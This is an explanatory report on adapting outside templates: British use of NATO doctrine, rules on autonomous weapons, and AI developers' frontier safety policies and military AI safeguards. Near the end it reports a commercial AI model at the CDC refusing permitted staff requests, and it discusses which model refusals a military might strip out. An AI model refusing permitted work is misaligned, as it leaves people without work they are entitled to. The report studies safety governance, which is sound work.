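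Britain has a standing rule for choosing between allied and national doctrine, which saves it from reopening the question with each publication. It dates from a 2012 directive called *Putting NATO at the Heart of UK Defence*, and *Joint Doctrine*, the doctrine team's web page, still gives the same preference. The team has three options, in this order:

1. Adopt the NATO publication as British doctrine without changes.
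2. Adopt it and add UK national elements where British practice differs or needs explaining.
3. Write a national publication, if NATO has no equivalent or Britain can't use the NATO one.

Under the second option, the staff may not change NATO's text or diagrams. They put each British addition in a box with a flag, and it prevails where its terms or processes differ from NATO's. Readers can therefore see what NATO's members agreed and what Britain added. This meets ISO/IEC's requirement that deviations be visible, and goes further by leaving the original wording intact.

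A country uses reservations to tell its allies what it won't do, and boxed additions to tell its own forces what to do instead. Without the additions, its officers would have to guess at the national rule, and without the reservations, its allies might be surprised by its actions.

Britain also reduces duplication when it writes its own doctrine. *UK Joint Operations Doctrine (JDP 01)* refers readers to the relevant NATO publications instead of repeating them, and explains matters such as how the British government handles a crisis. This keeps the national document short, but readers need the NATO publications at hand and must know which edition applies.

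### Four tenets or three

All other allied joint doctrine derives from NATO's *Allied Joint Doctrine* (AJP-01). The British version (2022) contains two small disagreements that show how the boxes work. The first concerns the tenets, the main ideas that should guide a commander in any operation.

| NATO's tenet | What it means | Britain's tenet |
|---|---|---|
| Mission command | Commanders set the aim and let subordinates decide how to achieve it | The same |
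| Manoeuvrist approach | Use strength against an enemy's weaknesses, mostly by indirect means | The same |
| Behaviour-centric approach | Consider how everyone's attitudes and behaviour affect the result, not just the enemy's | Integrated action, which covers similar ground |
| Comprehensive approach | Combine political, military and civilian efforts | No separate tenet |

Britain explains integrated action as a response to far more people being able to watch and judge what its forces do. It overlaps enough with NATO's behaviour-centric approach that a British plan and a NATO plan might look much the same. The difference would matter more in training, or if a headquarters used the tenets as a checklist. A British officer in a NATO command would have to work with all four NATO tenets, since those commands can't apply national doctrine.

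The second disagreement is over the fifth operational domain, after sea, land, air and space, which NATO calls cyberspace and Britain calls "cyber and electromagnetic". Suppose a multinational headquarters assigns one team to each domain and wants to jam an enemy's radios. A British officer would expect the team for the fifth domain to do it, but an officer who had read only NATO's list might not. If somebody notices the difference, the headquarters can solve the problem with one sentence in its orders.

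Other boxes do not contradict the allied text. One adds that war is violent, competitive and chaotic, and an annex describes the British approach to hostile acts that fall short of armed conflict. An organisation copying this method might separate the boxes that explain the original text from those that override it, because a reader in a hurry mainly needs the overrides.

### The delay between editions

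British staff formally begin work on the additions only after NATO has issued the final text. For AJP-3, the doctrine on conducting operations, this left a gap of several months:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| February 2019 | NATO issues the previous edition |
| September 2023 | Britain updates its additions to that edition |
| 6 August 2025 | NATO issues a new edition, effective on receipt, and tells holders to destroy the old one |
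| 4 September 2025 | Britain publishes the new edition without additions |
| 13 January 2026 | Britain publishes it with additions |

The UK published its national additions 160 days after NATO's new edition. For 131 of those days, British readers had a current NATO text that didn't mark where national practice differed, according to the update history of *Allied Joint Doctrine for the Conduct of Operations (AJP-3)* (2026).

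The procedure causes much of the delay. Britain's own process allows 40 working days for comments on a first draft and 20 for final approval, with 10 days of editing before each. That makes 80 working days, or 16 weeks, not counting time spent drafting and responding to comments.

The staff can evidently work faster. NATO issued AJP-01 on 19 December 2022, and Britain issued its version, with additions, in March 2023. The staff usually know during NATO's drafting that they will want additions, so they can prepare informally.

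Adding British rules to AJP-3 may also have taken more work. NATO's *Allied Joint Doctrine for the Conduct of Operations* (2025) rearranged the publication into three chapters and four annexes, added operations that combine all the domains, and aligned its approach to risk with ISO 31000, a civilian standard. Britain therefore probably couldn't just copy its old boxes of national text into the new edition.

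NATO's own delay may have been longer. A link left in the published file leads to a ratification draft whose name includes the date 23 February 2024. If that is roughly when ratification began, the last stages took about 530 days, compared with the 164 allowed in NATO's timetable.

An adopting organisation could shorten the gap between publishing a new edition and publishing its own additions by drafting them alongside the source body's final draft. Until they are ready, it could issue a single page listing the old additions that still apply. This page would matter most for legal limits, since a soldier who follows the new text in good faith might break a national rule that nobody has reprinted. Britain was still publishing doctrine before its national additions in July 2026, when it released a new edition of NATO's medical doctrine with the national elements to follow.

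### Human judgement over AI weapons

The same differences appear in rules on AI, although these are mostly policy rather than doctrine. NATO adopted principles for the responsible use of AI in 2021. Britain set out its position in *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible* (2022) and turned it into requirements for its forces and officials in JSP 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence in Defence* (2024). The American rule on weapons is DoD Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, which DoD revised in January 2023.

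| Rule | What it covers | Wording on people |
|---|---|---|
| NATO's principles | AI in general | "Appropriate levels of judgment and care", clear human responsibility and "appropriate human-machine interaction" |
| British policy | AI throughout defence | Clear means of human control throughout a system's life, and "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets |
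| US Directive 3000.09 | Autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons, with or without AI | Design that allows "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" |

None of the three requires a person to approve every attack. British policy accepts that a person may be involved either by supervising a weapon in real time or by setting its limits beforehand. "Human control" sounds stricter than "human judgment", since a commander can exercise judgement before launch and have no influence afterwards. But Britain applies human control across a system's whole life, including its design, so the practical difference may be small.

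The American directive is more specific about procedure. Senior officials must review certain autonomous weapons before development and again before fielding, although the deputy secretary can waive the reviews for urgent military need. Weapons must also complete an attack within the time and area that the commander intended. If they can't, they must stop the attack or request further instructions.

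An American unit might join a British-led battlegroup and bring a drone that circles over an area looking for tanks to attack. The commander sets the area, the type of target and a time limit, but can't recall the drone after launch. The drone might satisfy the American directive, and the British policy too if those limits are tight enough for the circumstances. It could be harder to reconcile with NATO's principles, which call for the ability to disengage or deactivate a system that behaves in an unintended way. Lawyers from the three institutions could reasonably disagree about whether an automatic time limit is enough.

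A boxed British addition wouldn't settle this, because it would prevail only for British forces. The battlegroup would need to agree on several points before the operation:

- which systems the joint rule covers, since Directive 3000.09 leaves out cyber weapons and JSP 936 has no such exception
- whether a person must exercise judgement when setting the limits, at launch or just before each strike
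- who may authorise a launch, and whether an officer from another country can veto it
- what the American unit will tell its allies about the drone's tests and failures

The simplest joint rule applies every country's restrictions, but this could forbid a weapon that each country would allow in some form. Alternatively, each country could follow its own rules, and the commander would need to know the differences when assigning tasks. A supplier's restrictions on military use could add another condition.

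Britain learned from legal issues arising from Iraq and Afghanistan that doctrine which teaches people how to think is not always enough, and that forces sometimes need to know exactly what they must and must not do. It puts those orders in separate tactical procedures, where an instruction such as "set a time limit before launch" would fit better than in AJP-01.

### Afghan forces built on an American model

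NATO's members can usually judge whether they have the staff and equipment for a doctrine, but the Afghan army that the United States built after 2001 had much less say. In *Reconstructing the Afghan National Defense and Security Forces* (2017), the Special Inspector General for Afghanistan Reconstruction (SIGAR), a watchdog that the US Congress set up, found that American officials had given advanced Western weapons and management systems to a force with low literacy, without enough training or working institutions to support them. This created a lasting dependence on foreign help.

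Afghan crews knew the Soviet-designed Mi-17 helicopter, and Afghan mechanics did most of its maintenance. The United States began to replace it with the Black Hawk, which depended heavily on contractors. *Why the Afghan Security Forces Collapsed* (SIGAR, 2023) notes that planners hadn't expected the air force to support itself before 2030. When the contractors left in 2021, the army lost much of the air support it had learned to fight with.

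The imported model was at most one of several causes of the collapse in August 2021. SIGAR considered the American decision to withdraw troops and contractors the most important cause, and also pointed to the Afghan president's frequent changes of commanders and the Taliban's effective campaign. The Afghan special forces also followed an American model, and they were widely regarded as the best units in the country. Unlike most of the army, they had worked closely for years with the same kind of foreign advisers.

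That comparison is not controlled, because the special forces also chose better recruits. Still, it fits the view that a borrowed doctrine can work if the lender also supplies the habits and support it depends on, and that problems start when the lender withdraws them.

### Ukraine's move to NATO standards

Ukraine had more control over what it borrowed. It is a NATO partner, not a member, so NATO invites it to adopt standards but doesn't ask it to ratify them. Under its 2016 reform plan, Ukraine aimed to have forces that could work with NATO's by the end of 2020. It reorganised its headquarters along NATO lines and, in 2020, separated the job of commander-in-chief from that of chief of the general staff.

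By one measure, Ukraine went further than many NATO members in adopting the alliance's standards. Ukrinform's *Ukraine has adopted more NATO standards than ten Allies* counts 292 standards and quotes the American analyst Phillip Karber, who said that Ukraine had adopted more than ten recent members put together. Such counts give a standard for forms the same weight as one for commanding a brigade, and they don't show whether soldiers use the standards. Karber was also arguing for Ukraine's admission to NATO.

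We can't tell from Ukraine's successful defence in 2022 how much NATO's methods contributed, although it is often taken as evidence that the reforms worked. Junior commanders who acted on their own initiative played a part. But *Preliminary Lessons in Conventional Warfighting from Russia's Invasion of Ukraine*, a Royal United Services Institute study by Zabrodskyi, Watling and colleagues (2022), credited massed fire from two artillery brigades with blunting the attack on Kyiv, a method Soviet-trained officers would have recognised. Russian mistakes also helped.

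Ukraine's 2023 counteroffensive showed the limits of teaching NATO methods quickly. Western countries trained new Ukrainian brigades for weeks or a few months, often in tactics that assume much stronger air support than Ukraine had. In *Stormbreak*, Watling and Reynolds (2023) found that a shortage of trained staff officers made it hard to coordinate larger attacks. They recommended more staff training, based on the tools and units Ukraine uses, because NATO's methods suit forces with a different structure.

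Ukraine's experience has also tested NATO's own standards. In an article for the Ukrainian site Babel, Andreikovets summarised a Reuters report that NATO planned to announce a stricter commitment on artillery shells at its July 2024 summit. The article included the remark that Ukraine had shown NATO's standardization to be "good on paper". In February 2025 NATO and Ukraine opened a joint centre in Bydgoszcz, Poland, to study the war and feed its lessons into training. NATO can now revise its methods using evidence from a force that had to adapt them in combat.

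## Writing an AI developer's safety policy from an outside template

AI developers that borrow a safety policy have no equivalent of NATO's process, in which a custodian looks after a common text and members ratify it and declare any reservations. The closest thing to a common source is METR, which has published two draft policies for developers to fill in. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a web page that also lists the companies' own policies, labels the drafts "illustrative only". Developers can change whatever they like, and outsiders can find out what changed only by comparing the policies.

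### From three policies to twelve

Anthropic published the first policy of this kind in September 2023. METR's first comparison of such policies, in August 2024, covered Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. All three described abilities that would make a model dangerous and promised stronger protection as a model approached those abilities. METR's second comparison, in March 2025, covered twelve companies.

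All twelve were among the twenty companies that promised, at the Seoul summit or later, to publish a policy. The other eight have done less:

- 01.AI, Inflection AI, Minimax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI had published nothing when METR compiled its list.
- IBM had summarised its existing practices without writing a framework for severe risks.
- Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on devices, which METR lists separately.

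Two large Chinese developers, Alibaba and DeepSeek, had neither signed nor published anything when *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the twelve policies.

The number of companies seems to have stuck at twelve, but the number of documents has kept growing. METR's *Published company policies* lists nine versions of Anthropic's policy, five of them from February 2026 or later. Google DeepMind is now on version 3.1 of its *Frontier Safety Framework*. Anthropic and OpenAI have each written a second framework that deals with legal duties, so the twelve companies now have at least fourteen frameworks. Companies wrote the first policies because of a voluntary promise, but much of the latest round is a response to the law. Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), which grades AI companies on safety, links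 this round to approaching compliance deadlines in the United States and the European Union.

### METR's template for developers behind the frontier

Most companies that might write a policy don't build the most capable models, and full testing for dangerous abilities is expensive. METR's *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI* gives them a cheaper place to start. It has two sets of rules. The "pre-frontier" rules apply at once, and a developer may stay under them while three conditions hold:

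- Its models score below a general capability threshold, which consists of ordinary tests of knowledge, mathematics and programming.
- They also score below the pre-hazard thresholds, which use tests closer to dangerous work, such as understanding laboratory protocols or finding weaknesses in software.
- The developer hasn't specially trained them on chemical or biological data, such as genetic sequences.

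The stricter "frontier" rules apply if a model reaches any one of the scores on the list. The US rule that gives a computer system the highest of its three ratings works the same way. Adding a test to the list can make the stricter rules start sooner, but not later.

METR supplies wording for most of the eight parts of a framework but leaves out the values. The developer has to fill in the scores, the definitions of the dangerous abilities, the committee that approves changes, the outside auditor and the person responsible for running the tests. Once a model crosses a threshold, the draft rules work roughly like this:

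1. The responsible person tells the chief executive, the auditor and the staff that the stricter rules now apply.
2. The developer tests the model for dangerous abilities, trying as hard as a malicious user with full access might. That can include training it further on harmful tasks and connecting it to tools.
3. The developer writes a safety case, a structured argument backed by evidence, for how much larger its next model can be.
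4. The committee and an outside organisation review the case and decide which dangerous abilities they can rule out.
5. If the developer can't confirm within four weeks of starting the tests that its security matches the model's abilities, it halts frontier development until it can.
6. The developer repeats the tests at least every six months. It also tests any model whose training used at least four times the effective computing power of the last one tested, a measure that counts better training methods as well as more chips.

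Before any of this, the developer consults the auditor every three to six months about its scores and its forecasts of when it will cross a threshold, and an external organisation checks compliance each year. The outside organisation's power in step 4 is probably the most demanding part of the template, and companies have shown little sign of copying it. Stelling and colleagues found that company executives typically have final authority in the published policies.

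METR warns that the rules in the stricter half of the template may not be adequate for the most advanced developers, and suggests making them considerably more detailed. For example, if a model's hacking ability reaches the dangerous level, its developer only has to study the possible harm and consider adding safeguards. A company that adopts the template should therefore start writing its own frontier rules well before it expects to need them.

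### Filling in a threshold

One of the pre-hazard tests is BioLP-Bench, which covers biological laboratory protocols. METR lists reference scores of 38.4% for the average human expert, 33% for OpenAI's o1 and 20% for GPT-4o, an earlier OpenAI model. METR leaves the threshold blank but wants it to be significantly below the scores of both the experts and the reference models.

Suppose a developer writes in 15%, and its current model scores 11%. Suppose also that its past models have gained about four points each time it doubled its training compute. If that trend continues, then

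score = 11 + 4 × log₂(C)

where C is the training compute of a future model divided by that of the current one. (The trend and the 15% are invented, but METR does ask developers to make forecasts of this kind.)

| Score | What it marks | Compute needed |
|---|---|---|
| 11% | The developer's current model | 1× |
| 15% | The threshold | 2× |
| 20% | GPT-4o | about 4.8× |
| 33% | o1 | about 45× |
| 38.4% | The average expert | about 115× |

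The five-point margin between 15% and 20% gives the developer time. If it quadruples its compute every year, which is two doublings, its models gain eight points a year. It would then take 5 ÷ 8 of a year, or seven and a half months, to go from crossing the threshold to matching GPT-4o. That may be plenty of time to run tests, but not to rebuild its security.

It makes more sense to work backwards from the time the company needs:

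threshold = reference score − (points per doubling × doublings per year × years of warning)

With a year of warning, the threshold is 20 − (4 × 2 × 1) = 12%. The developer's model is already almost at 12%, so the developer should begin preparing now. A threshold of 15% would have hidden this need.

The test result is uncertain too. If the test had 200 questions, a score of 11% would be compatible with a true ability of about 7% to 15%. A careful developer would compare the top of that range with the threshold, and would test its model with the same method used for the reference scores. The BioLP-Bench figures for o1 and GPT-4o come from single attempts, but GPT-4o's 57.4% on ProtocolQA, another biology test, comes from taking the most common of 32 answers. A developer that compared its own model's single-attempt score with 57.4% would probably overestimate its safety margin.

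Crossing the threshold doesn't necessarily mean the model is dangerous. METR describes simple tests as only an approximate guide to risky abilities, and sets the thresholds low because crossing one leads to a closer look. A false alarm therefore does much less harm than a missed risk, although a company with three engineers and no biologist may find the closer look hard to carry out.

### How the reference scores have aged

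METR's example thresholds describe the state of the art in early 2024, but its table of reference scores includes a GPT-4o version dated 13 May 2024 and the later o1. On BioLP-Bench, o1 scored 13 points higher than GPT-4o. A developer that wants an early-2024 baseline could easily copy the wrong row.

By August 2025 METR had stopped using those scores as its main guide. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework* (2025), a longer draft based mainly on the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, defines danger in other ways:

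| Ability | Earlier template | 2025 draft |
|---|---|---|
| Biology | Scores on protocol tests, with o1 and GPT-4o for comparison | Performance similar to Claude Opus 4, ChatGPT Agent or Gemini 2.5 Deep Think |
| Hacking | Scores on finding software weaknesses | Solving, half the time, challenges that take a median expert eight hours |
| AI research | Scores on programming tests | Completing, half the time, projects that take experts at least eight hours, or more than doubling researchers' speed |

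METR chose the three models for biology because their developers, as a precaution, had accepted that the models might have reached a dangerous level of capability and had added protections. METR presumes that a model with similar results is equally worrying unless better evidence, such as a laboratory study with novices, indicates otherwise.

An adopter using the earlier template today has to replace all the general scores. These are meant to show whether a developer is behind the frontier, which has since advanced. A small company's model could now probably beat GPT-4o and still be far behind the leaders, so the old scores would put almost every developer under the stricter rules. Some of the tests also leave little room to distinguish newer models from GPT-4o, which already scored 91% on HumanEval, a programming test.

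The hazard scores need more care, because a model that can help a novice make a pathogen doesn't become safer when its rivals can do the same. Suppose a developer always sets its biology threshold at three-quarters of the leading model's score. The threshold is 15% when the leader is GPT-4o, which scores 20%, and about 25% when it is o1, which scores 33%. It rises to 38%, the average expert's score, when the leading models reach 51%. Through routine updates, the developer would have stopped treating expert knowledge as a warning sign without anyone deciding to do so.

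AI companies' policies differ on whether to compare a model with a fixed baseline or with what is currently available. OpenAI measures biological help against the tools of 2021, so its threshold doesn't move. According to Stelling and colleagues, Google DeepMind makes comparisons with widely available models, and Meta's highest threshold applies only if a model would "uniquely" make an attack possible. The argument for a moving comparison is that holding back one model achieves little if people can get the same help elsewhere. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, has also said that a fixed threshold may put a careful company at a disadvantage. But with a moving comparison, each company's release lowers the bar for the next, so standards could fall across the industry without any company choosing to lower them. The case for a fixed threshold seems stronger for a company writing its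 first policy, since the company can still decide openly to accept a risk that the threshold has flagged.

xAI published specific capability thresholds in a draft framework in February 2025. In July it released Grok 4, whose results on hacking tests exceeded those thresholds, and in August it left the thresholds out of the final framework. Stelling and colleagues don't claim that the results caused the removal, and they found no explanation for it from xAI.

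The 2025 draft partly guards against stale thresholds by requiring that each risk have at least one level the developer's models haven't reached. When a model reaches the top level, someone has to write a new one, and METR has left much of that work to adopters. METR gives no second level for biological and chemical weapons, though it notes that companies at the first level will need one. It also gives no measurable level for manipulating people. The draft is in the public domain, so anyone may copy it.

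### Four ways of changing the form

G42 worked directly with METR, and OpenAI credits METR's proposal as an influence. It is less clear which outside documents Naver and Cohere consulted, so the table compares the companies' policies with the elements METR found across the industry.

| Company | Kept | Changed | Dropped or left open |
|---|---|---|---|
| G42 | Biology and hacking thresholds tied to safeguards | A governance board of its own officers, a start in three phases | Automated AI research, details of the highest deployment safeguards |
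| Naver | Regular testing, conditions for holding back a release | Final decisions by the board or its risk committee | Capability thresholds, security for model weights |
| OpenAI (2026) | Biology, chemistry and hacking thresholds | Legal definitions of harm, more kinds of risk | Levels for manipulation |
| Cohere | Red-teaming, a named person who approves releases | Risk judged by likelihood and severity in business use | Capability thresholds, conditions for halting |

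#### G42

G42 published its framework in February 2025 (The National, *Abu Dhabi's G42 launches new AI safety framework amid global concern*, 2025). It wrote the framework with METR and SaferAI, an organisation that rates AI companies' risk management. The framework has four levels of safeguards for deployment and four for security. Separating the two is useful because a model with few users might need little filtering but strong protection against theft. The company may release a model's weights to the public at the lowest security level.

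G42's main addition is a timetable, under which it planned to set up governance and basic security in the first six months and expand red-teaming and monitoring in the next six. If the first period began at publication, the company would not have been ready to do everything it had promised in the framework until early 2026. It is still better for a new adopter to disclose this gap than to imply that every safeguard already exists.

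G42's press release includes autonomous decision-making among the risks with clear thresholds, but its summary of the framework lists autonomous operation only as a possible future addition. Both omit automated AI research, one of METR's three main hazards. This omission may be reasonable for a company behind the leaders, but G42 could easily have included a short condition for adding the risk later.

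#### Naver and Samsung

The safety policy of Naver, a South Korean internet company, covers loss of control and misuse such as making biochemical weapons. Naver tests its systems every three months or when their performance rises sixfold. METR's template uses six months or four times the compute, so Naver's schedule is stricter. The sixfold rule depends on what Naver means by performance. On a test marked out of 100, a model that already scores above 17% can never improve sixfold, so only the three-month schedule would trigger new tests.

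Naver's strength is that its board or risk management committee has the final say. Among the twelve companies, only OpenAI gives its board a comparable role. But Naver's board has no capability threshold for deciding when a model needs extra protection.

Samsung's framework differs because it covers models that run on people's phones and other devices. Many controls in METR's drafts, such as monitoring customers' requests or sending unverified users to a weaker model, assume that the developer runs the model on its own servers. A developer can't rely on these controls once the model runs offline on a customer's device. The developer therefore has to build safeguards into the model or the device before the sale, and test more rigorously before release.

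#### OpenAI

OpenAI already had a safety policy, the Preparedness Framework, when it wrote its *Frontier Governance Framework* for Californian and European law. In its 28 May announcement, OpenAI (2026) described the older policy as the foundation and the new one as an application of the relevant parts to particular legal duties. In effect, the company adapted its own framework to a template written by legislators.

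OpenAI reused its main thresholds almost word for word. The old "High" and "Critical" levels for biology, chemistry and hacking became Tiers 2 and 3, with a new Tier 1 beneath them. The larger change was to the definition of severe harm:

| | Deaths or injuries | Financial loss |
|---|---|---|
| Preparedness Framework | Thousands dead or gravely injured | Hundreds of billions of dollars |
| Frontier Governance Framework | More than 50 deaths in one incident | $1 billion in one incident |

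OpenAI's new figures follow California's Senate Bill 53 but leave out the serious injuries that the statute counts along with deaths. Contamination that seriously injured 200 people and killed nobody would meet California's test, but it would count under OpenAI's text only if it fell under the general phrase "severe harm".

To match the EU's Code of Practice, OpenAI added manipulation and a broader loss-of-control category to the risks it covers. It has not set tiers for manipulation because it considers the subject too new and thinks monitoring after release works better than testing beforehand. The argument for monitoring is fair for influence campaigns, which depend on what many accounts do together. However, the code, as METR quotes it, requires measurable tiers for each risk the developer identifies. OpenAI describes its document as a public summary of the framework it keeps for EU purposes,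 so the full version may contain more.

The new framework is also less specific about what follows from each tier. The Preparedness Framework makes the release of a "High" model depend on its safeguards, and requires safeguards for a "Critical" model even during development. In the new framework, OpenAI promises to reduce risk to acceptable levels but doesn't attach particular measures to particular tiers. Anyone borrowing from OpenAI should read both, the new one for procedures, such as publishing a log of material changes, with reasons, within 30 days, and the older one for how it links thresholds to consequences.

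### Cohere and the argument from business use

Cohere changed the form more than the other three. Cohere sells models to companies for work such as summarising legal agreements and answering questions about company policy, and it argues that the risk of a model depends on who uses it, for what and with which data. Instead of asking what a model could do in the worst case, it estimates how likely a harm is in business use and how bad it would be:

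| Harm | Example | Likelihood | Severity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discrimination | Summarising applicants' résumés | High | High |
| Insecure code | Writing software for a firm's own servers | Medium to high | Medium to high |
| Malware | Someone requests code for a cybercrime | Low | High to very high |
| Child sexual abuse material | Someone prompts a writing assistant for it | Low | Very high |

The two low ratings are based on the controls that businesses normally place on how staff use their systems. Cohere treats capability thresholds for weapons or self-replication as guesses about the future. It points out that studies of biological risk often ignore the steps after obtaining information and don't systematically compare models with other sources such as the internet. It prefers risks that are "known, measurable, or observable today".

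A bank that buys a summarising tool is far more likely to face a discrimination claim than to have the tool help someone make a pathogen, so a policy that covered only catastrophes would not help it with the more likely harm. Stelling and colleagues scored Cohere among the best at prioritising risks.

The weakness is that a model keeps its abilities when its market changes. Cohere accepts that the same model would have a different risk profile in a consumer chatbot. A customer might put the model in a public app, a thief might copy it, or the supplier might sell it to a military on separate terms. In private deployments, Cohere has no access to customers' data or computing environments, so it would depend on the customer to notice a new use or a theft. The low likelihood in the table applies to today's customers, and the framework does not trigger a new assessment when the model becomes good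 at something dangerous.

Cohere's release rule makes this worse. The company considers a new model safe to launch when tests show no significant regression from earlier versions. Suppose the old model answers 4 of every 100 requests for malware, and one in ten of those answers works. If the new model also answers 4 but half of them work, the refusal rate is unchanged, yet working malware rises from 0.4 to 2 per 100 requests. Small losses can also accumulate. If Cohere treated any drop under two points as insignificant, five launches that each lost 1.5 points would lower a safety score by 7.5 points without breaking the rule.

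Evidence since the framework's publication has also weakened the case for leaving out biological risk. METR cites precautions for Claude Opus 4, ChatGPT Agent and Gemini 2.5 Deep Think. Three companies took the possibility that these models could help a novice make a weapon seriously enough to guard against it, though their precautions don't prove that the models could do so.

Cohere could keep its whole analysis of business use and answer most of the objection by adding METR's pre-frontier checks. These checks exempt a developer from expensive testing based on its models' scores, which it can measure again, rather than on its customers, who may change. Cohere would need to run a few cheap tests before each major release and have a rule for what happens if a score is too high.

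### How the twelve policies scored

Stelling and colleagues scored each policy on 65 weighted criteria, drawn from an earlier proposal that adapted risk management from industries such as aviation and nuclear power to AI. Scores on each criterion range from 0% for no mention to 100% for exemplary treatment, and a commitment worded "we may consider" scores lower than one worded "we will". The criteria form four equally weighted groups, so Cohere's overall score is (7 + 5 + 12 + 7) ÷ 4, or about 8%.

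| | Anthropic (highest) | OpenAI | G42 | Naver | Cohere (lowest) | Median of all twelve | Best text on every criterion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall | 34% | 33% | 24% | 10% | 8% | 18% | 51% |
| Identifying risks | 26% | 32% | 17% | 7% | 7% | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing risks | 21% | 28% | 18% | 7% | 5% | 17% | 28% |
| Treating risks | 41% | 38% | 24% | 8% | 12% | 21% | 54% |
| Governance | 49% | 35% | 38% | 17% | 7% | 20% | 75% |

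The scores are low partly because the standard is deliberately high. Aviation and nuclear power had decades to develop their practices, and Stelling and colleagues call their benchmark aspirational. They also list several reasons not to read the scores as measurements of safety:

- They read only the published frameworks. A company may do more in private than it promises, or less. xAI, for instance, released Grok 4 without the report on its testing that it had promised.
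- They scored whether a policy describes a process, not whether the process is any good. A company could earn points for a threshold that it had set far too high.
- Scoring took judgement, although several researchers checked the results and published their reasons.
- SaferAI, where the researchers worked, had helped to write G42's framework.

G42's third place may show that outside help produces a better policy, or that a policy written with SaferAI resembles what SaferAI's researchers look for. The scores can't distinguish between these explanations. Small differences in score also mean little. The paper gives G42's governance score as 38% in one place and 42% in another, and it ranks Meta slightly above Google DeepMind, while other assessors have ranked Google DeepMind well above Meta.

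Cohere's last place also needs careful interpretation, because many criteria assume that a policy should deal with catastrophic risk, and a company that rejects this premise is bound to do badly. But this doesn't explain its 7% score for governance. An internal audit, a board risk committee or a protected way for staff to report problems would be as useful to a business supplier as to any other company.

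The scores also describe policies that have since changed. Anthropic's 34% was for version 2.2 of its policy, from May 2025, and OpenAI's 33% was for the Preparedness Framework. In February 2026 Anthropic removed its promise to pause regardless of what competitors did, and published a long explanation. Google DeepMind explained less when it revised its framework in 2025. It replaced the names of three internal councils with "appropriate governance function", and dropped the twofold figure for speed-up from its definition of dangerous progress in AI research. Unless a company explains its changes, outsiders can't tell whether it has learned something or lowered its standards. METR's templates include a public change log, which is one of the easiest clauses to keep.

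The law may discourage companies from making precise promises. Under Senate Bill 53, a company can be fined up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework, and the statute leaves unclear what counts as a violation. The fine gives companies a reason to keep their promises, but it also gives them a reason to make fewer promises and word them less precisely, since "we may test" is much harder to violate than "we will test every three months".

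The last column of the table is the most useful for a company writing its first policy. A company that copied the best existing text on every criterion would score 51%, nearly three times the median. Some of that text comes from companies other than the leading developers, who had the top score on only 41 of the 65 criteria. For governance, a newcomer could take the yearly external audit from G42, the safety advisory group from OpenAI and the protected reporting channel from Anthropic. The newcomer would still need people to run these. Stelling and colleagues also caution that a practice that works for one company may not work for another.

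Even the best existing text on analysing risks reaches only 28%. None of the twelve policies states how much risk the company will accept as a combination of probability and severity. Numerical targets for safeguards are rare, though xAI's framework, as quoted by METR, requires a deployed model to answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry. A newcomer could borrow that kind of limit but would have to write most of the risk analysis itself. In July 2026, the Future of Life Institute found that the fuller frameworks from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI still sometimes lacked quantitative thresholds, independent audits and clear authority to decide.

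## Agreeing safety terms for AI models supplied to a military

An AI developer's frontier safety framework mostly governs what the developer does before releasing a model. Customers face other limits, such as the requests the model refuses and the uses the contract forbids. A military that buys a commercial model gets these limits with it, and suppliers wrote most of them for the general public. The military can change some of them itself but needs the supplier's help to change the rest.

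### The layers that reach a customer

The most detailed public description of these layers comes from a lawsuit between Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and DoD. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes three layers of protection for commercial Claude: training, safeguards that monitor for harmful activity and can sometimes intervene, and a usage policy. The contract with the customer is a fourth layer.

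| Layer | What it does | Who can change it |
|---|---|---|
| Trained behaviour | Makes the model answer some requests and refuse others | The supplier, by training a new model |
| Filters and monitoring | Check requests and answers, and may block them or raise an alert | Usually whoever runs the system |
| Usage policy | Lists what customers may not do | The supplier, though a large customer can negotiate its own version |
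| Contract terms | Make the policy binding and settle exceptions, updates and breaches | Both sides together |

Claude Gov, the version for national security customers, has a weaker second layer of safeguards than commercial Claude. Its monitoring gives each request a risk score but can't block anything. Anthropic can't see the scores or DoD's requests, and it can't alter or shut down a model that DoD has installed. To change the model's behaviour, Anthropic has to train a complete replacement, which DoD and its cloud providers test before approving it for use. DoD can therefore refuse changes to the trained behaviour but can't make them itself.

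The layers can also disagree with each other:

| | The model answers | The model refuses |
|---|---|---|
| The contract allows the use | Work goes ahead | The supplier blocks work it agreed to support |
| The contract forbids the use | The customer breaks the contract, perhaps without the supplier knowing | The model enforces the contract |

The top right case happened in 2025 at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). The CDC was using the commercial model, which refused some staff requests until Anthropic and its partners fixed the problem. The bottom left case is harder to detect. Anthropic's usage policy for military work was purely contractual, so the company relied on DoD to follow it.

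### Which refusals to keep

Mieke Eoyang, a former DoD cyber policy official, argues in Defense One's *Military AI needs guardrails* that some civilian limits don't suit a military, while others protect the force from its enemies and its own members. A model that discourages users from killing people, for example, is clearly unsuitable. Eoyang worries that a military might remove the protective limits too.

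Intruders who get into military networks with stolen credentials, as the Chinese hacking campaign Volt Typhoon did, could then use the military's own AI. A disgruntled service member might ask for help getting round security rules and selling classified data. Edward Snowden needed years to learn the National Security Agency's systems, but a model trained on a network's design might quickly show a novice where the gaps are. Eoyang also imagines a nuclear weapons guard whose conversations with chatbots lead them to believe that the world may be a simulation.

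Eoyang's argument suggests sorting civilian safeguards roughly like this:

| Civilian safeguard | Effect in a military | Possible replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Refusing to help plan an attack on people | Blocks lawful work | Allow it for units with that task, with a legal check |
| Refusing to write code that breaks into computers | Blocks lawful work for a few units, protects the force elsewhere | Allow it for cyber teams, block and report it for others |
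| Refusing to help someone evade security rules | Protects the force | Keep it and alert security staff |
| Responding carefully to a user who seems deluded | Protects the force | Keep it, with a rule on whom to tell |

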